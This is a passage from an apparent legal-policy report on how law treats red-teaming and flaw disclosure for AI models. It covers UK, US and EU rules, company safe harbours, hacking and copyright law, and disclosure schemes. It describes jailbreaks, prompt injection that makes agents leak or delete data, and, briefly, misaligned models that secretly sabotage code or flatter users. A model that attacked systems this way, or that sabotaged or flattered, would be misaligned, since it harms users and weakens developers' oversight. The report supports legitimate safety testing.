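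The ban on intimate imagery has no "without right" proviso, but testers have less need for one because the ban does not apply if the person depicted explicitly consents or if the image shows no identifiable person. A company can therefore test with adult volunteers or invented people. It should be careful about asking its own employees, who may not feel free to refuse. Consent can never make a test for child abuse material lawful.

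### Why a failed test may be a crime

Recital 15 confirms that the new bans do not prevent prosecution under other laws. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a separate crime, and no exemption in the AI Act makes it legal.

A provider thus has to show that its safeguards work, and the obvious way to check is to attack them. If the safeguards fail and the system produces illegal material, the tester may have committed an offence by creating it. Automated red-teaming increases this risk, since a tool may send thousands of prompts and one success may be enough for an offence. David Hanson, a British Home Office minister, told the opposition that companies were legally blocked from such tests or faced significant legal risk, and so could not identify when safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government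 amendments*).

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) concludes that developers, researchers and company representatives can face criminal liability for abuse material that other people generate with their model. Whether they are liable may depend on the type of image, the content moderation policy and the model's intended purpose. A researcher who releases an image model therefore has a reason, independent of the AI Act, to document the model's purpose and safeguards.

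Criminal law is also expanding from abuse images to the models that make them. The News' *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* describes a deal between negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states. Under the deal, designing or adapting AI systems to produce abuse material, or acquiring, possessing or distributing such systems, would be punishable by up to two years in prison. A model organism with this flaw could then be illegal before it had generated any images. Researchers would need an express defence to use the usual method of planting the flaw and testing whether auditors can find it.

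### Britain's authorised testers

In the UK, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister make regulations that give authorised persons a defence to certain offences. The defence can cover activities carried out during, or in connection with, tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material or was made or adapted to do so.

The offences include making and possessing indecent images of children, creating fake intimate images of adults, and possessing extreme pornography. They also include possessing a manual on child abuse, so the scheme can extend to chatbots that produce only text. Hanson explained that the government had widened an earlier version, which dealt with abuse imagery, to cover advice on grooming and the two kinds of adult material.

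*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government press release, gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers. A memorandum to the UK Parliament adds that the minister may authorise people inside the Home Office. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, let the minister suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaching the conditions a criminal offence punishable with a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that the government also planned a group of AI and child-safety experts to help prevent leaks and support the testers, who may find the work distressing.

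The power to make these regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but the ordinary criminal law still applies to testers until they hold an authorisation under approved regulations. According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for images they create, and that Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

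The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in the August 2026 version of the Act. A government factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. A red-teamer might try to use the offence's defence for people who act to prevent or detect crime, but she would have to prove it at her own trial, and few employers would ask their staff to take that risk. The factsheet instead presents the testing scheme as the way for relevant organisations to possess such a model lawfully.

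The scheme solves the problem for a developer or charity that the minister is willing to authorise. It offers less to a university group that wants to develop new safeguards, because the statutory purposes concern what a technology can do, not how to improve it, although "in connection with" may be broad enough to cover that work. An independent researcher would need her own authorisation before she started. A British defence also cannot protect a test team in London from the law of another country where its servers or colleagues are based.

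### The American position

US federal law did not protect adversarial testing of AI models for child sexual abuse material when Mithani (2025) interviewed Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who studies the subject, for *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Some states, such as Arkansas, had made an exception for it in their own laws, but a state exception does not bind federal prosecutors.

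The risk is harder to judge because a tester cannot be sure in advance whether the First Amendment will protect what a model produces. Pfefferkorn (2024) explained in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that it protects some AI-generated CSAM but not the rest, which includes fake pornographic images of real teenagers.

Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow safe harbour passed by Congress. The alternatives are quicker but weaker:

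- The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute. It did something similar in 2022, when it adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law. A later administration could withdraw the letter.
- The president could issue an executive order, with the same weakness. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office.
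- Individual companies could negotiate private agreements with the department, which would not work for a whole industry.

The main objection to any safe harbour is that offenders could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn would therefore limit immunity to people the company employs or has under contract. This is sensible, since a general research exemption would be hard to defend when anyone caught with abuse material could claim to be studying it. But the limit would exclude the outside researchers who find many flaws in other kinds of AI system. The British scheme is potentially wider, because a minister can authorise a charity that has no contract with the developer.

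Legal protection for red-teaming also faces political resistance. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see it as a favour to large technology companies that deserve punishment. After the Grok scandal, she argued for it again in a *New York Times* article in January 2026. According to Newser's summary, she called for immediate hearings and compared the delay to the one before 2022, when the government protected security researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

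According to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*, a bill introduced by Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim aims to remove child sexual abuse material from AI training data, gives legal protection to companies that follow its guidelines in good faith, and funds research on automated detection. That protection is designed for screening datasets, so it would not obviously help red-teamers, who attack finished models.

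### What testers do instead

Testers who cannot lawfully test for an ability directly look for indirect evidence. Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, suggests checking whether a model has separate, lawful abilities that it could combine into an unlawful one. A tester can measure each lawful ability without creating anything illegal.

Such a proxy provides little evidence about whether a product's refusals and filters would hold under attack. It may also make models with cleaned training data seem safer than they are. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had filtered about 94% of the examples of one concept out of a model's training data. In preliminary results from a harmless test case, the model could still combine that concept with another, so removing most of the relevant data may not remove the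 ability.

Some developers work through partners who may lawfully hold the material. Mithani reports that in the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is the only group with federal authorisation to handle it. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, an organisation that exists to protect children, said that his team has to wait for feedback from authorised partners when a model performs badly, which slows the work. He said the team would do more red-teaming itself, but "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". His account is direct evidence that the law deters safety work.

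Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, promised in 2024 to follow design principles from Thorn that include red-teaming for abuse material. Few describe their tests. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts carry out such tests, but gave no details. Companies may say little out of legal caution, but as a result outsiders cannot compare methods or check whether the tests are any good.

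An outsider who comes across such a failure by accident, as the independent researcher in Project C might, would normally save the output and repeat the attack to prove that the flaw is real. But the saved output may be illegal to possess, and a second attempt would be deliberate. It is safer to stop, make no copies, and describe what happened in words to the company or to a hotline for reporting abuse material.

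## Testing someone else's model: company terms, hacking law and copyright law

The AI Act's exemptions do little for an outside red-teamer, who has few duties under the Act. Her risks come from contract, computer-crime and copyright law, which the exemptions don't change. The company whose model she attacks could close her account, sue her for breaking its terms or accuse her of hacking.

A tester avoids most of these legal restrictions if she can download the model. On her own computer she needs no account and enters nobody else's system, so only the model's licence restricts her. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why so many red-teamers worked on Meta's Llama models. But her copy lacks the filters, tools and users of the real product, and the strongest models run only on their developers' servers.

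### What seven companies allowed in 2024

Most of that paper's 23 authors had done such research themselves. They compared the published policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They looked at what access each company gave, whether it paid for reports of flaws (a "bug bounty"), and whether it promised not to sue researchers. They also checked whether each company disclosed how it enforced its rules, explained its decisions to users and heard appeals.

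The terms of service for most popular systems prohibited jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's refusals. This ruled out much of the research the field depends on. A company could close a researcher's account for jailbreaking without giving a reason. Only Google and Inflection offered users any justification for enforcing their terms, and the authors found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

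Enforcement was often lax, particularly at OpenAI, but the authors knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. The one case they describe in detail is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced existing works. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly and without warning. Each suspension cost him his subscription fee, hundreds of dollars in all, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

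Some companies promised not to sue researchers, but they wrote those promises for traditional security problems such as break-ins to user accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher could rely on their promises only as long as the company approved of her work.

This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how often. The paper draws on informal conversations among colleagues and omits most details to protect people's anonymity. By its own account, it does not include researchers who avoided the field for fear of liability. It also describes a less visible effect, in which researchers choose tamer problems, such as text instead of images, because an offensive result is more likely to get their accounts suspended. If that is common, published red-teaming makes models look safer in the areas where testing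 is riskiest for the tester.

### The legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments that would cover any behaviour a company's usage policy forbids, not just security flaws.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who researches in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under hacking law, bring no claim for circumventing technical protections, and waive its terms of service as far as the research requires. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would confirm that she had acted in good faith.

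The technical safe harbour concerns researchers' accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, would review applications for access independently and promptly, and would reinstate accounts it suspended by mistake. It could not refuse research on the grounds that the results might embarrass it.

Researchers would also have to test only the systems a company had listed, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service, and if they came across other people's data, they would have to stop testing and delete their copies.

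Under the proposal, criminals could not get legal protection just by claiming to be researchers. The legal promise depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would not be protected. This works well for lawsuits but less well for controlling account use, because a company has to decide whether to block a request for a nerve-agent recipe when it arrives, and a researcher's request looks like a terrorist's.

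The paper therefore suggests letting universities and non-profits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for their accounts. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role in studies of Meta's social media data. An independent researcher would first have to find an institution willing to vouch for her. For companies that do not want to share control, the paper proposes a transparent appeals process, which would help researchers only after they had lost access.

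They also warn that a company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal liability. This is true for illegal images, which no company can permit. But a promise offers more protection under hacking law than they suggest, because the main offence is access without authorisation, and a computer's owner can authorise access.

### What the companies offer now

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors found the limits of both phrases unclear. In June 2026, OpenAI's disclosure page still invited good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities and directed them to its bug bounty.

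The underlying bans remain in place. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 forbid users from bypassing its safety mitigations. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids jailbreaking for harmful outputs without the company's prior authorisation, which at least implies that researchers can ask for it. Google opened a bug bounty for AI products in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks, which it prefers users to report through the product itself.

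Companies sometimes pay testers to do things they otherwise ban. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards against a whole set of questions about biological weapons. Both companies selected the participants, and OpenAI required a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes give a few testers clear permission, but a scientist who wants to publish may find the terms too restrictive.

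None of this provides the general protection that Longpre and colleagues proposed. A researcher still has to work out for each company whether it wants reports of the kind of flaw she is looking for.

### When a prompt might be hacking

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. The computer's owner can also sue, but usually must have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

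A paying customer is authorised to use a chatbot, so the dispute would be about whether she exceeded that authorisation. The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer was paid to search a database for a licence plate. He was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers access to parts of a computer that are closed to the user, not improper reasons for using the parts that are open.

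On this reasoning, ordinary jailbreaking is probably not a crime under the CFAA. A customer who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison gets an answer the company did not want to give, but she gets it from a part of the system she was entitled to use. The company could argue that its filters are barriers and she broke through them, and that the Supreme Court expressly left open whether contractual limits count as well as technical ones. This argument seems weak for a model's own refusals, which make certain answers harder to get but don't close off any part of the computer. It is stronger for a separate filter that blocks access to something.

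The tester's legal risk grows with what the model can access. Suppose the chatbot is an agent that can open the company's files, and her prompt makes it return another customer's records. Those records were off limits to her, and it should not matter that she got them with an English prompt instead of a stolen password. If her prompt made the agent delete the files, she might also face the CFAA's separate offence of damaging a computer.

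A banned researcher who opens a new account is in a worse legal position than one who only breaks the terms. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation by continuing after Facebook told it in writing to stop. An automated suspension notice may be less clear than a lawyer's letter, but a researcher who has received either would struggle to claim she thought she still had permission.

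In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal district judge decided that breaking those terms would not be a crime under the CFAA. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, although *Van Buren* supports the same conclusion.

Longpre and colleagues recount that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. An allegation made in defence against a copyright claim is far from a prosecution, but it might still frighten a researcher without a newspaper's lawyers.

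### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

The US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the CFAA applies only if the researcher accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". She must also do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety.

The policy does not prevent companies from suing, and it does not bind state prosecutors, who have hacking laws of their own.

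The policy clearly covers some AI research. A prompt that makes an agent leak emails exposes a security flaw. A test of whether a hiring model marks down women does not, because nobody can use the unfairness to break in. Misalignment falls between the two. A coding model that secretly sabotages its user's software looks much like a security problem, but a model that flatters its users does not. The policy's phrase about flaws and vulnerabilities limits what a researcher may look for. The later words "security or safety" describe only what she must do with her findings.

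The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American organisation that supports legal protection for this work, says existing protections may not cover research on subjects such as discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic output and synthetic intimate imagery. It reports that the Justice Department confirmed this gap and, after the 2024 copyright ruling, was considering protection for people who disclose AI flaws. The department does not seem to have extended its policy on security research since then. In 2026 CyberScoop still described the policy as one on security research, and said the private sector was trying to match it for AI.

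The gap may matter less than it appears. Most bias tests consist of ordinary questions asked from an ordinary account, which is probably not unauthorised access. Researchers who get into closed systems have the most need of a promise not to prosecute, and they are usually looking for security flaws. The exception is a researcher who has been banned and returns to finish a study of bias. She faces a real risk of liability under the CFAA, and the policy probably does not help her.

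### Copyright law and digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so the section can apply to someone who breaks encryption to examine a program, even if she copies nothing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions.

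One of these exemptions already covers good-faith security research, but the researcher must have lawfully acquired the device on which the program runs or have permission from the owner of the computer. The exemption could help someone who takes apart a robot she has bought. It is of little use for testing a hosted chatbot, because the model runs on the company's servers and she would need the company's permission.

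In 2023 a petitioner asked for a new exemption to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for security researchers, supported a broader version for research into AI "trustworthiness". The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote in favour of protection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considers the request under the heading "Generative AI Research". The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

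The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that the Copyright Office saw no need for an exemption partly because section 1201 does not apply to the usual testing methods. Using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban or getting around a limit on the number of requests does not circumvent an access control within the meaning of the section. If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201 for any of these, the researcher can now cite the Office's reasoning in response.

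Such an explanation is weaker than an exemption. It does not cover other techniques, so someone who breaks encryption to study bias in a model could still be liable, even though doing the same thing on their own device to look for a security flaw might be lawful. It also does not affect the CFAA or contracts. The legal status of the three methods therefore differs considerably across the three kinds of law.

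| What the researcher does | Company terms | CFAA | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account | Usually a breach | Probably lawful | Does not apply |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Usually a breach | Serious risk, above all after a written warning | Does not apply |
| Evades a limit on requests | Usually a breach | Uncertain; worse if the service slows or fails | Does not apply |
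| Breaks encryption on the company's server | A breach | Probably an offence | Illegal without an exemption |

The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the first comments on ten proposed classes, with replies due by March 2027. The Office intends to recommend renewing the exemption for security research until October 2030, according to its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026).

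There is no clear sign of a second attempt at an exemption for AI research. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions. He describes proposed classes on captions, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but does not list all ten. The deadline for petitions passed in August, so anyone who missed it will probably have to wait for the next cycle. Campaigners may reasonably have focused their effort elsewhere, since the 2024 ruling suggests that section 1201 was never the main obstacle.

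In the one statement about AI that Gayed reports, the Office confirmed that the exemptions for text and data mining let academics at non-profit institutions break digital locks to compile training data for AI models. Publishers had objected to these exemptions. The exemptions could help a university assemble material for a model organism, but they give it no right to test anyone else's model.

### HackerOne's standard promise

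HackerOne runs bug bounties and disclosure programmes for other companies. In January 2026 it published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), an adopter agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The adopter also agrees to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim.

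This comes close to the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. It covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs as well as security flaws. HackerOne's guidance also addresses their complaint about "sole discretion". A company may not decide by itself that research was in bad faith, or withdraw the protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree about good faith, both should look to established practice.

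The promise applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls, so it is narrower than its name suggests. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's language model. The bank can authorise attacks on its chatbot, but it cannot give permission on behalf of the model's developer, who may notice repeated jailbreaks and act against the bank's account.

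Adopting the framework also does not change the scope of a company's programme. If the programme lists a website and a mobile app but no chatbot, the AI safe harbour adds no protection. The framework has no equivalent of the technical safe harbour, so adopting it does not commit a company to keeping its automated systems from suspending an account, even if the company waives parts of its terms.

It is unclear how many companies have signed up. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and others as customers, but customers have not necessarily adopted the AI promise. They must opt in to it, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research is on by default in new programmes. Adopters display a badge on their programme page, so researchers can check before they start. HackerOne makes money from these programmes and so benefits from presenting the problem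 as solved, but a written promise that researchers can save is still much better than guessing.

### Evaluators under the AI Act

The AI Act gives outside testers one official route to access a model. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies, if the documents it requested are not enough to show this, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses.

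The terms of service pose little risk to an appointed expert, because her access comes from a legal power rather than a customer contract. But researchers cannot appoint themselves, and the AI Office decides which models to examine and when. Experts must also be independent of AI providers and have proven expertise. Article 92 lets regulators investigate problems they already suspect, but independent red-teamers are useful largely because they find problems nobody suspected.

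Developers who sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before its release. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. They also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards.

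Under the Code, companies also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The promise is the closest European equivalent to the two safe harbours of 2024 because it covers both lawsuits and account bans. Its default limit on delay is shorter than the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues envisaged.

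The Code's promise to evaluators probably does not cover someone who tests a chatbot from her own account without applying, because companies publish criteria and choose among applicants. The promise binds only signatories, and only for models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused. If a signatory banned a researcher in breach of the Code, she could complain to the AI Office but would struggle to enforce a voluntary commitment in court.

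For everyone else in the EU, national criminal law applies, building on a 2013 directive. The directive requires member states to punish intentional access to an information system "without right", at least where the intruder breaches a security measure and the case is not minor. Under Recital 17, breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. That favours a customer who only sends prompts, but recitals are not binding, and member states may criminalise more than the directive requires. Some countries also protect security researchers by statute.

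European copyright law is slightly more favorable to testers than section 1201. Under the EU's Software Directive, a person entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works, and a contract cannot take that right away. This could help someone who tests AI software installed on her own computer. It is less likely to help with a hosted chatbot, since she never receives a copy. Lawyers can also dispute whether a model's weights are a "computer program".

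### Project C: the testing

If the independent researcher in Project C only sends prompts to the company's chatbot and reads the replies, she has probably committed no crime under the CFAA or the European rules, and section 1201 does not apply. She has very likely broken the company's terms. The company is unlikely to sue her over that, because it would have to prove what losses her questions caused and would draw attention to the flaw. She is more likely to lose her account.

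A researcher can reduce her risk before she begins testing. If the company has adopted a safe harbour, she should save a copy and check that it lists the chatbot and covers unsafe answers as well as security flaws. If it hasn't, she can ask the company for permission in writing. Some researchers will prefer not to ask, because a refusal would leave them worse off than silence: they could no longer say they thought the company would not mind. She should not test from an account she needs for other work.

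During the test she should stay away from other customers' data and from anything that could slow the service. If the chatbot offers her a file that belongs to someone else, she should stop without opening it to check whether it is real. If the company suspends her, she should appeal rather than open another account, even though the Copyright Office would not consider opening one a violation of section 1201.

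Many companies can also change a hosted model without telling anyone, so she should record the date, the model's version and her exact prompts as she goes. Otherwise, the company may be unable to reproduce the flaw by the time she reports it.

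## Reporting a flaw: disclosure rules and what security research law teaches

The researcher in Project C now has a record of a working attack and must decide whom to tell and when to publish. For about thirty years, the standard answer in software security has been coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes the details only after an agreed time.

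### How disclosure works for software

The finder first sends the software's maker a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The maker confirms the problem, and the two agree on a publication date, often 90 days away. The maker then writes a patch and distributes it to users. Finally, both publish, and the flaw usually gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. If the maker does not reply, or the flaw affects several companies' products, a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can step in.

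The private period gives users a chance to install the patch before attackers learn of the flaw. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, which might otherwise never fix it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which disclosure by outsiders improved security and led companies to patch much faster.

### Where AI flaws fit badly

Some AI flaws fit this procedure well. The law firm CMS reports that security researchers found that around 100 models on a large repository ran malicious code when loaded. The repository can remove such files, as it would any other infected software. Jailbreaks and misaligned behaviour are harder to handle.

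A jailbreak may have no patch. The developer can train the model to refuse a particular prompt, or add a filter, but a reworded prompt may still get through. When a 90-day disclosure deadline passes, the attack may be harder but still possible, so publishing it would help attackers too. If the model has open weights, even a good fix does not reach the copies people have already downloaded.

A misaligned model usually misbehaves only some of the time, which makes the flaw hard to confirm. Suppose a coding model inserts a security hole into 3% of the programs it writes. If the developer's staff repeat the researcher's prompt 20 times, there is a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that they will see nothing wrong, and they may close the report as impossible to reproduce. The researcher therefore has to report the failure rate and the number of trials, whereas one working example is often enough for a software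 bug.

Many AI flaws affect several companies' models because the models have similar designs or training data. Someone who reports a flaw to only one developer leaves the other companies' users exposed, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

People may disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. A customer database that strangers can read is clearly flawed, but whether a chatbot flatters its users too much depends on what its developer meant it to do.

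Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, noted that MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, had recognised two flaws in machine learning systems. They proposed a parallel procedure for AI with its own catalogue, "Common Flaws and Exposures". Participants at an event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference tried out the approach. According to Longpre and colleagues, they received documents stating a model's purpose, submitted statistically valid reports of where it fell short, and could take disputes to an independent panel.

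This procedure deals with two of the difficulties, because a statistical report can describe a tendency and a panel can compare the model's behaviour with a written statement of its purpose. But the statement has to be precise enough for the model to violate, and the developer has little incentive to write one that is. The procedure also cannot supply a patch where none exists.

### Proposals and reporting schemes

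In 2025 Longpre and other researchers from Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes its three proposals:

- A standard report form, with rules of good faith such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy.
- Legal and technical safe harbours, which Longpre and others had already called for in 2024.
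- A "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass reports to every affected developer and keep a public record of known flaws and the efforts to fix them.

Longpre told Stanford HAI that people who find flaws currently either email the developer and never hear back, or shame it on social media, and that neither ensures a fix. The coordination centre is the most ambitious of the proposals because it requires competitors to share information. It would also suit AI best, since a flaw in one model often exists in others.

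In 2026 many of the same researchers presented FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that puts part of this plan into practice. They first surveyed 12 systems for sending reports to developers, security bodies and public databases of AI failures. Only three accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's form for security flaws had 7 fields, while MITRE's form for AI incidents had 53. Some AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The team found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

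FLARE-AI first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the person to the appropriate authorities and accepts no report, because even submitting the evidence may be illegal. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this. For other flaws, the tool asks follow-up questions that depend on the earlier answers. Only six fields are compulsory, so reporters can finish quickly or add details such as the model's version.

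The reporter can then download the report or send it in one step to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The tool does not store reports centrally, so there is no collection of unpatched flaws for an attacker to steal. But a reporter who sends a working jailbreak to thirty recipients has to trust all of them. If a dangerous attack works on many models, it may be safer to describe it in general terms first and give the full prompt only to developers who confirm they need it.

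A demo of FLARE-AI is online, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The tool does not format reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, and recipients do not have to act on the reports they receive.

### The coordinators under NIS2

EU law gives people who find software flaws some official help. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's 2022 law on the security of networks and information systems, requires each member state to appoint one of its computer emergency teams as a coordinator. Under Article 12, which Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art.7 — 13)* reproduces, the coordinator acts as a "trusted intermediary" between the finder and the company if either asks. It identifies the companies concerned, helps the finder and negotiates when the flaw will be published. According to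 the recitals on EUR-Lex, it should also manage flaws that affect several organisations. This role is close to that of the coordination centre Longpre and colleagues want for AI.

Much depends on what counts as a vulnerability. Belgian law, as reproduced by the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, follows the directive and defines it as any weakness in an ICT (information and communication technology) product or service that a "cyber threat" can exploit. A hosted chatbot is plausibly an ICT service. A prompt that makes an email agent forward its user's messages to a stranger clearly exploits a weakness in the agent.

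A jailbreak that produces instructions for a poison is less certain to qualify. The EU's Cybersecurity Act defines a cyber threat as anything that could harm information systems, their users "and other persons". Read literally, that includes poisoning victims, so the definition could cover the jailbreak, although a security team used to handling stolen passwords may not see it as its job. Misalignment fits less well because often nobody is exploiting anything. A model that sabotages its user's code unprompted harms the user, but the definition seems to assume a threat that exploits the flaw.

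The directive gives people who find flaws much more help than legal protection. Under recital 60, member states should try to address researchers' exposure to criminal liability and "are encouraged" to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting them and to exempt them from civil liability. Under recital 62, disclosure should not harm the person who reports the flaw. Neither recital is binding, so a finder's protection depends on the country.

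### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in their products. Under the timetable on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, and within a month for an incident. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to CMS.

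**Which AI products it covers.** The Act applies to "products with digital elements", including software. Technology's Legal Edge (2026) calls the line between software products and online software services one of the Act's tricky points. The Commission approved guidance on this in July, which cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* summarises. Software that runs on the user's device is a product, but a service reached only through a browser generally is not.

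A hosted service can still count as part of a product if it processes data remotely, the product needs it for one of its functions, and the manufacturer developed it or was responsible for its development. Suppose an AI developer offers its chatbot both on a website and as a phone app. The app is a product, and it can't answer anything without the model on the developer's servers, so the model probably falls under the Act as part of the app. If the developer offered only the website, the same model with the same flaw would probably fall outside the Act.

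CMS argues that any business that builds a product on another developer's model and sells the product under its own name is a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, whether it rents the model or downloads an open one. CMS also treats fine-tuning as a strong indicator of a substantial modification, which can make the modifier a manufacturer too. A small fine-tune could therefore give a company duties under the Cyber Resilience Act without making it a provider of a new general-purpose model under the AI Act. A university that publishes a deceptive model is less likely to have these duties, since the guidance says that sharing open-source code on a public repository is generally not placing it on the market.

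TechTarget explains that a flaw is "actively exploited" only if attackers have used it in a real attack. A researcher who finds a flaw by careful testing therefore does not trigger the duty to notify. But if her report contains evidence that criminals already use the same attack, the company has 24 hours to send its warning. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that manufacturers do not control how they learn of an exploited flaw, and that a customer complaint or media report also starts the 24-hour period.

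The Act gives people who find flaws more influence than legal protection. From December 2027, when most of its other duties begin, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and an address for reports. From the same date, Article 15 will let anyone voluntarily report a flaw to a national coordinator or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But the article still allows criminal prosecution, so someone who broke into a system gains no immunity by reporting what she found there.

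### Countries that shield researchers

Belgium and Portugal have put such immunity into their laws. Germany and the UK have proposed it.

| Country | Position in early December 2026 | Main conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | In force since 15 February 2023; revised in October 2024 | Necessary and proportionate acts; quick reports to the company and the national centre; no publication without the centre's consent |
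| Portugal | In force since 3 April 2026 | Sole aim of improving security; immediate reports; no economic advantage; no breach of data protection law |
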